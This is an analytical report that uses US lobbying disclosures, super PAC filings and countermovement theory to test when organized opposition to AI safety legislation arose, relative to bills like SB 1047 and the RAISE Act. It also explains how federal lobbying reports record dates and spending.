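# Lobbying and political spending records as evidence of when organized opposition to AI safety policy arose

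## The question, the two sides and the dates that matter

In the United States, organizations that pay people to influence lawmakers generally have to report it, and committees that spend money on elections have to report that too. These reports are public, and many since 2023 have concerned artificial intelligence, so they can be used to date the growth of two opposing camps. Safety advocates are the people and groups seeking binding rules or oversight to reduce severe risks from advanced AI, such as large-scale cyberattacks or a loss of human control over the systems. The opposition consists of the people, firms and groups that organize against such rules. Lawmakers in Washington first gave safety advocates serious attention in 2023, and by the end of 2025 the advocates had won laws in California and New York. An organized and well-funded opposition appeared over the same years, and the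 question is whether it arose after the advocates' gains.

If the opposition organized after safety advocates won something, their success helped to produce it, and further laws will probably meet more resistance than the first ones did. If the opposition was already in place, some of the safety advocates' own organizing was a response to it. Both camps may instead have grown out of the release of ChatGPT, which gave companies many reasons to lobby on AI that have nothing to do with safety rules. The timing also matters to advocates deciding whether to back a strong bill that is unlikely to pass, because they would want to know whether just proposing it creates opposition that lasts after the bill is gone.

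Dates can rule out some causes, though they cannot prove one. A group that hired its lobbyists before anyone had proposed a bill was not reacting to that bill, unless it saw the bill coming. Groups could have seen California's best-known AI safety bill coming, for example, because State Senator Scott Wiener published an outline of it in September 2023, about five months before he introduced it.

### Movements and countermovements

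The terms "social movement" and "countermovement" come from sociology. Simin Fadaee, in a chapter of Derichs and Fennert's *Women's Movements and Countermovements* (2014), describes a social movement as collective action by people who consciously aim for or against a particular change, with more organization than a crowd and less than a formal bureaucracy. A countermovement is an organized effort that arises to oppose the goals or gains of an existing movement, though Fadaee notes that scholars disagree about whether it must oppose an actual movement or can simply resist a social change. David Meyer and Suzanne Staggenborg's 1996 article *Movements, Countermovements, and the Structure of Political Opportunity* describes countermovements as networks that share many of the concerns of the movement they oppose and press competing claims on the state. Brulle and Aronczyk (2019), in *Environmental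 Countermovements*, use that description for the American campaign against climate policy.

Any definition that says a countermovement "arises" in response to a movement implies that the countermovement came second. Calling the opposition to AI safety rules a countermovement therefore assumes the order of events before checking any dates, so "the opposition" is the safer name until the dates are established. "Countermobilization" is easier to work with because it refers to organizing, hiring or spending in response to the other side, which either side can do.

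In the American conflict over abortion, each side has mobilized after a victory by the other. After *Roe v. Wade*, the 1973 Supreme Court decision that legalized abortion nationwide, opponents of abortion turned at once to Congress and tried to pass a constitutional amendment banning it, as Staggenborg (2024) recounts in *Movement and Countermovement Mobilization in the US Abortion Conflict*. When the Court overturned *Roe* in 2022, supporters of abortion rights mobilized. Both sides seem to have understood that a threat could help them mobilize, since each was eager to declare itself the loser after a mixed ruling in 1992.

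### Three conditions for a countermovement

Meyer and Staggenborg, as described in Fadaee's chapter in Derichs and Fennert, propose that a countermovement emerges under three conditions: the original movement shows signs of success, its goals threaten some group's interests, and political allies are available to help the opposition organize. For AI, these conditions may have arisen at different times.

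The first condition requires only signs of success. In Fadaee's account, public attention, good press or a place on a legislature's agenda can be enough to alert opponents, while a movement that seems likely to fail rarely provokes opposition. By that standard, opponents of AI safety rules could have begun reacting in the spring of 2023, before any government in the United States had adopted such rules. The second condition concerns goals, so a bill can satisfy it on the day of its introduction, and a later veto does not change that. The third depends more on elections and committee chairs than on anything safety advocates do. An opposition that grew sharply after January 2025, when a president hostile to his predecessor's AI order took office, may have been responding to an opportunity.

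The claim that "the opposition followed the gains" is narrower than the theory behind it. Opposition that rose after a proposal but before any law would still be a reaction, but to the threat of a law rather than to a gain.

Meyer and Staggenborg also argue that opposition is more likely to become a sustained countermovement when it can present the conflict as one over larger values. A dispute over national strength or economic freedom might keep an organization going for years, but a dispute over how large a model must be to trigger a reporting duty probably would not.

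### What happened in older conflicts

Opposition to abortion is one of Fadaee's examples of a countermovement provoked by a movement's progress. Staggenborg writes that opponents were already mobilizing before *Roe* in 1973, alarmed that several states had reformed their abortion laws and that a first freestanding clinic had opened in New York in 1970. They drew on the infrastructure of the Catholic Church. A researcher who started counting in 1973 would credit the whole countermovement to *Roe*, while a count from the 1960s would show that state reforms set it off and *Roe* sped it up. States have also moved ahead of Congress on AI, so a count of opposition to AI policy should start early and include the state capitols.

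In climate policy, by contrast, public attention and the prospect of regulation were enough to prompt organized opposition. Brulle and Aronczyk begin with the NASA scientist James Hansen's Senate testimony in June 1988, which brought climate change to public attention. The following year the George C. Marshall Institute, a conservative think tank, issued the first report in a program designed to cast doubt on climate science. Congress had imposed no limits on carbon emissions in the meantime.

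Many of the organizations that opposed climate action were also older than the issue. The Wise Use movement grew out of a revolt by western ranchers and miners against federal land laws, and many of its groups later opposed climate action. Conservative think tanks had already been campaigning against environmental regulation in general, and the oil industry's trade association had run a two-million-dollar public relations campaign from 1946. The founding date of such a group is weak evidence of when it joined the fight over climate. Likewise, when a trade association or think tank takes up AI after decades of other work, the useful date is when it began working on AI safety rules.

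The best statistical evidence that opposition follows policy comes from Furuta and Bromley (2025), in *Globalizing opposition to pro-environmental institutions*. They used the founding dates of organizations that oppose climate science or policy to track their presence in 162 to 164 countries from 1990 to 2018. They estimated how the odds of a country having such an organization varied with the strength of its environmental commitments, measured by treaties in force, the age of its environment ministry, the number of domestic environmental organizations and the climate laws enacted each year. Countries with more extensive environmental policies and structures were more likely to have an opposing organization, but those with higher emissions per person, more oil revenue or more industry were not. Bromley told Stanford University (2025) that such organizations "tend to emerge after pro-environmental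 policies are institutionalized in government."

That is a close parallel to the question about AI, and it supports the idea of a reaction. But a country that builds ministries and signs treaties also tends to gain organizations of every kind. Furuta and Bromley control for this with an index of general organizational growth, but the index is correlated with their environmental measures, in some cases strongly (between 0.31 and 0.76), so the two are hard to separate completely. Most of the opposing organizations are in the United States, and comparing countries by whether they have any such group cannot show when the American ones multiplied. Showing that requires dated records from a single country.

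Researchers have used such records before. *Growth and Decline of Opposing Movements* (2021) follows 26 gun control groups and 29 gun rights groups from 1945 to 2015, drawing partly on government records. The researchers expected from theory that the two sides would be roughly symmetrical, but they found significant asymmetries. The two camps in AI policy may also have grown at different paces or by different means.

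### Is a lobbying company part of a movement?

A company that lobbies for its own interests does not look much like a social movement, and some sociologists would say it cannot be part of one. Fadaee, in Derichs and Fennert, separates movements from interest groups, whose main purpose is to influence public policy and which have tighter organization and a more definite membership. One older definition in the chapter restricts movements to "non-institutionalized means", and a registered lobbyist is about as institutionalized as means get. On this view, an AI developer that hires a lobbying firm is simply doing what large companies do. (The objection also catches a good part of the other side, since safety advocates work largely through staffed nonprofits, some with lobbyists of their own.)

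Scholars of climate politics draw the line differently. Brulle and Aronczyk count corporations, trade associations, lobby groups and public relations firms as part of the climate countermovement, alongside think tanks and foundations. They cite an earlier scholar's remark that countermovements "typically represent economic interests directly challenged by the emergent social movement." Brulle (2022) treats coalitions of fossil fuel companies and their trade associations as a large part of the climate countermovement.

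The dates are the same whichever side is right. If a company registered its first AI lobbyist in March 2024, that date stands whether one calls the act mobilization or business as usual. The objection does matter for deciding which companies to count. Companies also lobby on AI to win contracts, shape copyright law or get power lines built, and none of that is opposition to safety rules. A firm counts as part of the opposition only if there is evidence that it opposed such rules.

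### The dates

This report compares each record with the events below. A gain is an adopted law, order or commitment that safety advocates sought, or the defeat of a measure they opposed. A threat is a proposed rule that would bind firms if adopted, which makes it a threat to the firms but an opportunity for the advocates. A setback is the loss of a gain, the defeat of a proposed binding rule, or a federal move to block state AI laws (preemption).

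| Date | Event | Mark |
|---|---|---|
| November 30, 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT | None |
| May 30, 2023 | The nonprofit Center for AI Safety publishes a one-sentence statement on the risk of extinction from AI; the heads of leading AI companies sign it | None (attention only) |
| July 21, 2023 | Seven AI companies announce voluntary safety commitments at the White House | Gain (not binding) |
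| October 30, 2023 | President Biden signs Executive Order 14110 on AI | Gain |
| February 7, 2024 | Wiener introduces SB 1047 in California | Threat |
| August 28–29, 2024 | California's legislature passes SB 1047 | Threat |
| September 29, 2024 | Governor Gavin Newsom vetoes SB 1047 | Setback |
| January 20, 2025 | President Trump revokes Biden's order | Setback |
| May 22, 2025 | The US House passes a budget bill with a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws | Proposed setback |
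| June 12, 2025 | New York's legislature passes the RAISE Act | Threat |
| July 1, 2025 | The US Senate votes 99–1 to remove the moratorium | Gain |
| September 29, 2025 | Newsom signs SB 53 | Gain |
| December 11, 2025 | Trump signs an order against state AI laws | Setback |
| Later in December 2025 | Governor Kathy Hochul signs the RAISE Act | Gain |
| June 4, 2026 | Two members of the US House propose preempting state AI laws for three years | Proposed setback |

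Biden's order was the first federal measure to put a duty on developers of the largest models, who had to report their safety tests to the government. It lasted less than fifteen months. SB 1047 would have gone further. It required developers of the most expensive models to write and follow safety plans and to be able to shut a model down, and it exposed them to lawsuits by the state's attorney general. SB 53, which Newsom signed a year to the day after vetoing SB 1047, is milder. It requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents. The RAISE Act is similar. Colorado's AI law of May 2024 is not in the table because it deals with discrimination by automated systems rather than severe risks, though it also gave companies a reason to lobby.

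Preemption has dominated the federal debate since the December 2025 order. The June 2026 draft came from Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. It would suspend state laws and write existing federal AI programs into law, according to Kelley (2026), in *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*. That arguably makes it a partial gain, but a safety group quoted in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) said the plan did too little to counter the dangers of advanced AI.

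Resistance to preemption also extends beyond safety advocates. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026), the privacy group EPIC has contested every federal attempt at preemption since December 2025, arguing that no president or agency can erase state AI laws. Its campaign is countermobilization too, this time in response to federal action.

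The order of these dates limits what each record could show. No state had an AI safety law of this kind before September 2025, so any opposition that organized in 2023 or 2024 was reacting to attention, voluntary promises, Biden's order or bills, if it was reacting to safety policy at all. The nine months from the SB 1047 veto to the Senate vote of July 2025 are the most revealing, because safety advocates won nothing of note in that time and lost Biden's order. If the opposition kept growing through those months, recent gains by safety advocates would be a poor explanation, and better candidates would be pending state bills, friendlier politicians in Washington or the ordinary growth of an industry. December 2025 is much harder to interpret, because a setback and a gain came within about a week of each other and few public records are detailed enough to separate the responses to them.

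Four kinds of public record can be compared with these dates. Quarterly federal filings under the Lobbying Disclosure Act name the organizations that pay for lobbying in Washington and the issues they lobby on. State reports cover lobbying in the capitols where SB 1047, SB 53 and the RAISE Act were decided, and some states' reports list individual bills. Super PACs, which may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates, report their donors and spending to the Federal Election Commission. Nonprofits' annual tax returns, filed on Form 990, show the income, spending and grants of think tanks and advocacy groups on both sides, but often not until a year or more after the money has moved.

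## Rival explanations for the growth of AI lobbying and what each predicts

*Generative Influence*, a report for the watchdog group Public Citizen (Tanglis and O'Grady, 2026), shows that federal lobbying on AI was flat from 2020 to 2022, rose sharply in 2023 and kept growing through 2025. At least five explanations fit that pattern. Opponents of safety rules may have reacted when such rules gained ground, or earlier, when they were only a threat. They may have organized because allies came to power. Companies may have lobbied more because AI became a large business after ChatGPT, or government attention may have drawn lobbyists of every kind. Several of these explanations could be true at once, since a venture capital firm and a hospital association can start lobbying on AI in the same month for different reasons, but they make different predictions about who started lobbying first and when.

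### Opponents reacted to gains

The simplest explanation is that some companies organize in response to safety advocates' successes. A new law, order or commitment costs these companies money, limits what they can do, or makes further rules look more likely, so they hire lobbyists or fund groups when they otherwise would not have.

The general version of this argument in political science is disturbance theory. David Truman proposed in 1951 that interest groups form more or less spontaneously when an economic or political change disturbs people's lives and makes them aware of a shared interest. According to the summary in Walker's *The Origins and Maintenance of Interest Groups in America* (1983), the new group may then disturb other people, who organize in turn, and the waves continue until the system settles. In an earlier business example, American companies greatly expanded their political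 operations in the 1970s, which *Business of America Is Lobbying* (2012) treats as an understandable response to new regulation and social pressure.

Being hurt may not be enough to make a group organize. The economist Mancur Olson objected in 1965 that people who share a threat often leave the work to others, because they will benefit whether or not they contribute. This objection applies less to the largest AI developers than to most groups. Lowery, Gray and Monogan explain in *The Construction of Interest Communities* that in Olson's model, free riding declines when there are few potential members. SB 1047 would have bound only the developers of the most expensive models. The objection applies more to AI startups, which are numerous and individually have less to lose.

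A bigger problem is that researchers have had trouble finding countermobilization in lobbying records. Lowery, Gray and colleagues (2005), in *Reconsidering the counter-mobilization hypothesis*, looked for it in health care lobby registrations in the American states during the late 1990s and found little evidence of it in the short term. Conger and Djupe (2016), in *Culture war counter-mobilization*, did find it among religious right and gay rights groups in the states from 2001 to 2010. But those groups exist largely to fight over causes, unlike most companies that lobby on AI, so the health care result is probably the closer comparison. Even so, a count of registrations misses any increase in lobbying by organizations that have already registered, and Microsoft and Meta had lobbyists in Washington long before 2023.

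### Opponents reacted to threats

A company that expects a bill to hurt it has good reason to lobby before the bill passes, because lobbying is most useful while legislators can still amend or kill it. A serious bill should therefore prompt lobbying by the companies it would bind, and that lobbying should peak before the final decision.

This explanation is hard to test because the analyst must decide which bills are serious. Baumgartner, Larsen-Price and colleagues (2009) report in *Congressional and Presidential Effects on the Demand for Lobbying* that members of Congress introduce more than eight thousand bills in each two-year term, of which only about four hundred become law. State legislatures add many more, and no company can organize against all of them. An analyst who sees lobbying rise can nearly always find an AI bill introduced shortly before and attribute the rise to it. A fair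 test requires naming the threatening bills in advance, then checking whether the companies they covered lobbied more than other companies.

The gains explanation and the threats explanation both describe opposition as a reaction, but the choice between them can change whether lobbying appears to start before or after the event that prompted it. Suppose a developer first reported lobbying on AI safety in Sacramento in May 2024, when SB 1047 had been before California's legislature for three months and Newsom's signing of SB 53 was sixteen months away. A researcher who compared that date only with state laws would conclude that the opposition came before safety advocates had won anything and so could not have been a reaction to them, while one who compared it with bills would conclude that the developer had reacted promptly.

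Successful opposition makes the confusion worse. SB 1047 was vetoed, as its opponents wanted, so a list of safety advocates' gains omits the bill and any lobbying it provoked. If heavy lobbying tends to defeat bills, a researcher could find gains mostly where opposition was weak, even if safety advocates' bills had provoked all of the opposition.

The period after a bill's defeat is more informative. If a company began lobbying only because of SB 1047, its lobbying should have fallen after the veto in September 2024. Continued lobbying would be harder to interpret, because the company could reasonably have expected another bill.

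### Opponents organized when allies came to power

The opposition may also have existed for some time but had little to gain from spending more. Donald Trump's election in November 2024 raised the likely return on lobbying, since a friendly administration could revoke Biden's order and try to override state laws. On this account, opponents then spent more in the hope of winning those changes. This explanation applies the sociologists' point about political allies to a particular date.

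Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies, fits the account well. It paid outside lobbyists $1 million in 2025, more than three times what it paid in 2024, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead*. Its co-founder Marc Andreessen was advising Trump at the time.

But a friendly government might not lead to more lobbying. A company might save its money when officials already share its views, or its executives might talk to the White House directly. Baumgartner and colleagues found that in fields where presidents traditionally lead, such as defense, more presidential activity went with less reported lobbying. They suggest that lobbyists had shifted to the executive branch, where the law requires less disclosure. The year 2025 also brought New York's RAISE Act and the fight over a federal moratorium, so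 a jump in annual spending would not show whether companies were responding to new allies or new threats. A rise in the weeks after the 2024 election, before state legislatures had got far with their 2025 bills, would be better evidence that a friendly government increased lobbying.

### AI became a large business

Most of the growth in AI lobbying may have had little to do with opposition to AI safety policy. After ChatGPT, companies in nearly every industry began to sell or use AI. More of them had money at stake in federal policy, and some hired lobbyists. AI lobbying would then have grown even if safety advocates had won nothing, so evidence of a reaction to safety advocates has to include something beyond this baseline growth.

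The theory behind this account comes from biology. In *The Population Ecology of Interest Representation* (1996), Gray and Lowery argued that the number of lobbying organizations depends mostly on their environment, as the number of animals in a habitat does. Their model has three terms. "Area" is the potential constituents, such as the firms in a trade. "Energy" is the policy issues in play and the uncertainty about their outcome. "Stability" matters mainly after upheavals such as wars. A larger area supports more lobbying organizations, but each additional firm adds fewer of them, because similar organizations compete for the same members and money. For AI, this implies that lobbying should spread from industry to industry as companies adopt the technology, and that its growth should eventually slow.

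Some evidence supports this explanation. *Economic change and the supply of interest representation in the American States* found that growth in state economies and shifts between their sectors helped determine the number and mix of organized interests from 1997 to 2007. In the AI filings, Tanglis and O'Grady found that software companies accounted for less than a third of corporate AI lobbying in 2025, and much of the rest came from fields such as health care, finance and manufacturing.

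All five explanations of AI lobbying imply a higher total after 2023, so the rise is not evidence for this one over the others. Lowery, Gray and Monogan showed how easily totals can mislead by comparing population ecology with Olson's theory. Population ecology predicts that the number of firms that lobby will rise more slowly than the pool of firms with a stake in the issue, while Olson's theory predicts that free riding will reduce the share that lobby. If the pool of firms with a stake in AI doubled from 100 to 200 and the number that lobby rose from 50 to 80, the figures would fit both predictions, because the number lobbying would have grown by only 60% and the share would have fallen from 50% to 40%.

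It is also unclear whether more firms necessarily means more lobbying. Microsoft stayed out of Washington for as long as it could, as Leech, Baumgartner and colleagues (2005) note in *Drawing Lobbyists to Washington*, even though it was already a very large company. They argue that government itself creates the demand for lobbying.

### Government attention drew lobbyists

Lobbying is expensive and lawmakers ignore most issues, so an organization risks wasting its money on one that Congress never takes up. A hearing suggests that Congress may act, and organizations then start lobbying, whether they support action, oppose it, or only want an exemption.

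Leech and colleagues tested this with more than 45,000 federal lobbying reports from 1996 to 2000. The law then sorted lobbying into 74 issue areas and required reports every six months. The researchers matched 56 of those areas, covering about 85% of the lobbying, to a database of congressional hearings. They added federal spending and the number of firms in each area where those figures were available. They counted organizations with their own lobbyists separately from hired lobbying firms.

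Each additional hearing in an area was associated with about 1.7 more lobbying reports from organizations and about three more from hired firms. Areas with a lot of lobbying in one period tend to have a lot in the next, so a stricter test controlled for the previous level. The effect of a hearing then shrank to about a quarter of a report for organizations, which was only marginally significant, and about two reports for hired firms. Federal spending had a small effect, and the number of firms had no detectable effect.

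That last result is weak evidence against the business explanation because it rests on only 42 observations from 21 issue areas. Leech and colleagues acknowledge that the number of firms in an industry changes little over so short a period, which would make any effect hard to see. The number of companies with a stake in AI, by contrast, changed a great deal after 2022. The finding about hearings is stronger because Baumgartner and colleagues repeated the analysis over sixteen half-year periods. With the same control for earlier lobbying, twenty extra hearings were associated with about four more registered organizations and about 41 more registrations by hired firms. Hired lobbyists respond faster because a company can sign a contract with an outside firm more easily than it can open a Washington office. If attention drew lobbyists to AI, registrations by outside firms should rise first.

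The weakest part of the explanation is the order of events. The main tests compared lobbying with hearings in the same half-year, so lobbyists could have helped bring about the hearings. Studies that tested the order more closely have not found attention coming first. *Living in the moment* (Lowery, Gray and colleagues, 2004) found that state lobbying moved at the same time as legislative agendas, with little support for a lead or a lag in either direction. *Timing is Everything?* (Berkhout, Carroll and colleagues, 2011) used the door passes that lobbyists need to enter the European Parliament, which give much finer dates than annual registrations. It found a significant order in only nine of 64 policy areas, and the direction varied. The published version (2013) likewise concluded that interest groups neither lead nor lag bursts of legislation.

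Berkhout and colleagues suggest that the results are mostly null because pooling two kinds of organizations can hide the pattern in each. Some organizations lobby permanently and may push an issue onto the agenda, while others, such as a tire manufacturer, lobby only when policy affects their business. A count that combines frontier AI developers with retailers and hospitals could hide both patterns in the same way.

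Attention to AI also depends partly on safety advocates. If their warnings helped put AI on the congressional agenda in 2023, they indirectly caused some of the lobbying that followed, even by companies with no view on safety rules, and that lobbying does not belong in the baseline.

### Industry may have moved first

Companies may also have organized against regulation first, leading safety advocates to fear they would lose and their donors to fund a response. The clearest possible example is the reaction to Leading the Future, a super PAC network launched in August 2025 with backing from Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. An encyclopedia entry, *Leading the Future*, says that former members of Congress, including Brad Carson, acted in response to the network's creation. *Consider supporting Alex Bores*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, urges support for Bores,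 a New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act, arguing that the industry wants to show that "anyone who stands up to big AI companies is doomed." In April 2026, advocacy organizations asked a group of Democrats to refuse the network's support, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026).

This cannot explain where the safety movement came from, because its advocates were seeking rules well before August 2025, but it could explain why they began to spend heavily on elections. Truman's theory allows for this, since each wave of organizing can set off the next. It may therefore be more useful to ask who reacted to whom over a particular bill or election than which side started it.

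### What each explanation predicts

| Explanation | What should move first | Among which organizations | In which record | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gains | A law, order or commitment, followed by opponents' hiring and spending | Firms that the measure binds, and their trade groups | Federal filings after October 2023; state reports and super PAC filings after September 2025 | Most of the opposition's growth comes before any gain |
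| Threats | A serious bill, followed by opponents' lobbying, then the decision on the bill | Firms that the bill would bind | State reports that name the bill, in California in 2024 and New York in 2025 | Those firms do no more than others while the bill is pending |
| Allies | The 2024 election, followed by lobbying for preemption | Opponents with ties to the new administration | Federal filings from late 2024 | Growth was just as fast before the election |
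| Business | AI sales and investment, followed by lobbying | Firms in many industries, including those that no safety bill would bind | Federal filings from early 2023 | Growth is concentrated among firms facing safety rules and jumps when bills appear |
| Attention | Hearings and bills, followed by lobbying | Supporters and opponents alike, with hired firms ahead of in-house staff | Federal filings on the issues Congress takes up | Only one side grows, or lobbying grows on issues that Congress ignores |
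| Industry first | Industry spending, followed by safety advocates' hiring and fundraising | Safety groups and their donors | Super PAC filings and nonprofit tax returns | Safety groups had already grown before the industry organized |

Firms that a safety bill would not cover are especially useful for comparison. If they increased their AI lobbying as fast as the firms the bill would cover, and in the same months, a reaction to the bill was probably not the main cause of the growth.

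### What the participants say

Josh Vlasto and Zac Moffatt, the leaders of Leading the Future, presented it as a response to their opponents. They described "a vast force out there that's looking to slow down AI deployment" and called their own side "the counterforce going into next year" (quoted in Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *OpenAI's president and Andreessen Horowitz are helping lead a $100 million Silicon Valley push*). They also complained of "a patchwork of regulation". The group launched eight weeks after the Senate removed the moratorium on state AI laws, a measure both OpenAI and Andreessen Horowitz had supported, and while the RAISE Act awaited the governor's decision. Their account is therefore consistent with a reaction to their opponents' gain in the Senate, to the threat of the RAISE Act, or to both.

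Andreessen Horowitz's head of government affairs, Collin McCune, gave a reason more about national competition, saying that without the right policies, "we risk ceding the future of AI." By July 2026 the network's spokesperson, Jesse Hunt, spoke of "a deep bench of pro-innovation champions", according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026).

Political groups find it easier to raise money against a powerful enemy, so the claim of a "vast force" needs checking. The safety side did become well funded. Gage (2026), in *The AI Factions*, reports that by November 6, 2026, super PACs run by safety advocates and AI populists had spent $44.4 million on elections, against $27.9 million from the technology investors' side. But those totals date from more than a year after the launch, so they do not show what Vlasto and Moffatt faced in August 2025.

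Watchdog groups attribute the growth to corporate power. Tanglis and O'Grady write that the surge in AI lobbyists "has effectively throttled federal regulation of AI." The Tech Oversight Project calls Leading the Future the "brainchild" of OpenAI's chief political strategist, Chris Lehane, who has said of it, "That's not OpenAI." After the 2026 midterms, Public First, a group on the safety side, claimed "a crushing blow to the AI industry’s anti-regulatory efforts" (quoted in Stan 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). These statements address what the industry's money does more than why the industry began to spend it. Public Citizen's count cannot prove that lobbying throttled regulation, because it includes everyone who mentions AI, whatever their position. Congress had also passed no major AI regulation in the years when AI lobbying was flat.

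Lobbyists tend to attribute the growth to the technology. "The ChatGPT moment was real for a lot of folks," Joel Richard of the firm Invariant told Bloomberg Government, adding that every sector was looking for market advantages or government contracts. Keenan Austin Reed, who runs the Alpine Group, said, "Every client has AI embedded now." These accounts are good evidence for the business explanation because lobbyists know why their clients hire them, although they also profit when companies believe that everyone needs an AI lobbyist. But the accounts describe the typical client. The few companies that fought SB 1047 could have had quite different reasons, and their filings would barely affect the total.

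## What a federal lobbying filing records and when

The Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995 (LDA) requires paid lobbyists in Washington to register and to report on their work every quarter. These reports are good evidence that an organization lobbied on a subject in a given quarter. They are weaker evidence of how much it spent on that subject or what outcome it wanted, and they seldom show the exact day its lobbying began.

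### Who has to file

An organization whose own employees lobby files one registration (form LD-1) and counts as its own client. An outside lobbying firm files a separate registration for each client. Neither has to register unless someone involved meets the legal definition of a lobbyist. The Secretary of the Senate and Clerk of the House's *Lobbying Disclosure Act Guidance* (2025) defines a lobbyist as someone who works for pay, makes more than one lobbying contact for a client, and spends at least 20% of their time for that client on lobbying over any three-month period. A lobbying contact is a call, message or meeting on policy with a member of Congress, a congressional aide, White House staff or certain senior officials elsewhere in the government. Research and planning for these contacts count toward the 20%.

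An outside firm does not have to register for a client that pays it $3,500 or less a quarter for lobbying, and an organization with its own lobbyists does not have to register if it spends $16,000 or less a quarter on lobbying. In practice, the contact and time tests usually decide who has to register, according to Inside Political Law's *LDA's Registration Thresholds Increase for Lobbyist Employers and Lobbying Firms* (2025). The thresholds were $3,000 and $14,000 until January 2025. The Clerk of the House's *Notices and Announcements* show that they did not change between January 2021 and the end of 2024, so they cannot explain why AI lobbying jumped in 2023.

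Under the time test, a firm can lobby for a client without having to register. In one of the guidance's examples, two lawyers at a firm work for the same client. One talks to officials but spends only 15% of her time for the client on lobbying. The other spends 25% of his time for the client on lobbying but never contacts an official. Neither is legally a lobbyist, so the firm does not have to register, however much the client pays.

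Registration is due within 45 days of the day the client hires a lobbyist to make more than one contact, or the day the lobbyist makes a second contact, whichever comes first. After that, a quarterly report (form LD-2) is due 20 days after each quarter ends, around the 20th of January, April, July and October. Registrants must keep filing until they terminate the registration, and they tick a "no activity" box for quarters without lobbying. Anyone who counts those reports as lobbying could miss the end of a campaign.

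### An OpenAI report, field by field

OpenAI's *Lobbying Report* (2026) covers October to December 2025, the quarter when Trump signed his order against state AI laws and Hochul signed the RAISE Act.

| Field | OpenAI's entry |
|---|---|
| Registrant | OpenAI OpCo, LLC |
| Client | Self |
| Lobbying expenses | $890,000 |
| General issue codes | CPI (computer industry), CPT (copyright, patent and trademark), SCI (science and technology) |
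| Specific issues | Artificial intelligence under all three codes, with copyright, cloud computing and infrastructure, cybersecurity and privacy under one or more |
| Contacted | Senate and House under all three codes; White House Office under CPI and SCI; Commerce and Labor departments under SCI |
| Lobbyists | Meghan Dorn, Justin Oswald, Chan Park and Matt Rimkunas |
| Signed | January 20, 2026 |

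The Clerk of the House's list of general issue codes includes the computer industry, railroads and minting, but not AI. Organizations that lobby on AI have to pick a broader code and write AI in as free text. Researchers therefore find AI lobbying by searching for keywords, as Tanglis and O'Grady did.

The Clerk's notices through July 2026 announced no new codes, and reports filed that month still used the old ones. Anthony Cimino signed one such *Lobbying Report* (2026), filed from Anthropic's San Francisco address, which has entries on AI under seven codes, including defense, energy, health and labor. The House and Senate were still developing a new disclosure system in mid-July, according to the Clerk of the House's *Assignment of Unique Identifiers for Reports Filed by Registered Lobbyists* (2026).

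The free text varies widely in detail. Under the official guidance, the entry should by itself inform the public of the specific issues, and a bill number alone is not enough. OpenAI's entries name no bill, regulation or executive order. The words "artificial intelligence" do not seem to meet that standard, and they do not show whether OpenAI's lobbyists discussed preemption that quarter. The report from Anthropic's address is much more detailed and names more than a dozen bills.

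Even a detailed report has no field for support or opposition. Jeffrey H. Starr signed another *Lobbying Report* (2026) five days before Cimino signed his, and the two reports list at least four of the same bills, including the Chip Security Act and the AI OVERWATCH Act. Starr's report also mentions "extreme risks to public safety from uncontrolled superintelligence," which suggests that the organization behind it is on the safety side. But neither report shows whether the filer wanted the bills to pass, and a company lobbying against them could have listed them the same way.

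Researchers have to find a company's position in other sources. In *Corporate Stances on Societal Issues in the U.S.*, Conway, Hall and colleagues (2026) took lobbying spending from Senate filings, but they used language models to read about 52,000 news articles and press releases to learn where 836 large companies stood on issues such as climate change and abortion.

### What the dollar figure includes

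The $890,000 in OpenAI's report is a single estimate for the whole quarter, and the form has no place to divide it by issue. This matters less for OpenAI, because AI appears under every issue code in its report, though the figure still mixes copyright with everything else. It matters much more for larger companies. Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026) reports that Microsoft's lobbying in early 2026 also covered tax, digital trade, children's online safety and software patents, while Meta's covered encryption and cross-border data flows. If Microsoft's total rises in a quarter when an AI bill is pending, readers cannot tell from the filing whether the bill was the reason.

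Filers round to the nearest $10,000, so a lobbying firm that earned $5,700 from a client reports $10,000, and one that earned less than $5,000 gives no figure. The rounding hardly affects OpenAI, but it could badly distort the trend for a small advocacy group. Adding up filings can also count the same money twice, because an organization with its own lobbyists includes payments to outside firms in its total, and those firms report the same payments as income.

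Some federal lobbying reports also include spending on state and grassroots lobbying because of the tax code. Most organizations with their own lobbyists can choose how to calculate their expenses, and they tick a box to show which method they used. Method A uses the LDA's definition of lobbying, which excludes grassroots campaigns and lobbying of state governments. Method B, for charities and similar nonprofits, and Method C, mainly for companies and trade associations, use tax definitions that include both. The guidance forbids filers using Methods B and C to subtract those costs from their federal report.

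Suppose a company spent $500,000 lobbying Congress in the summer of 2024 and $300,000 fighting SB 1047 in Sacramento. It would report $500,000 under Method A and $800,000 under Method C. A researcher could then mistake opposition to a California bill for a surge of lobbying in Washington.

A filer that uses a tax method must keep it for the whole calendar year, so changes of method happen in January. A company that switched in January 2025, just as Trump took office, might appear to have responded to friendlier politicians when it had only changed its accounting. Comparing the method boxes from one year to the next would show the switch, but not how much of the total went to state lobbying.

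### Dating the start of lobbying

The date an organization "started lobbying on AI" could be the date it hired someone, the date of the registration, the first quarter in which a report mentions AI, or the date that report became public. These dates can be far apart, as they were for Andreessen Horowitz's contract with BGR Government Affairs, a Washington lobbying firm. BGR's *Lobbying Registration* (2025) lists the subject of the work as AI and digital assets.

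| Date | Where it comes from | For this contract |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring | Effective date on the registration | March 1, 2025 |
| Registration | Signature on the registration | March 20, 2025 |
| First reported quarter | Period of the first quarterly report due | January 1 to March 31, 2025 |
| Publication of that report | Filing deadline | By April 21, 2025 |

The registration shows that the work began about six weeks after Trump revoked Biden's AI order on January 20. The quarterly report alone could not have shown this, because the revocation and the contract fell in the same quarter.

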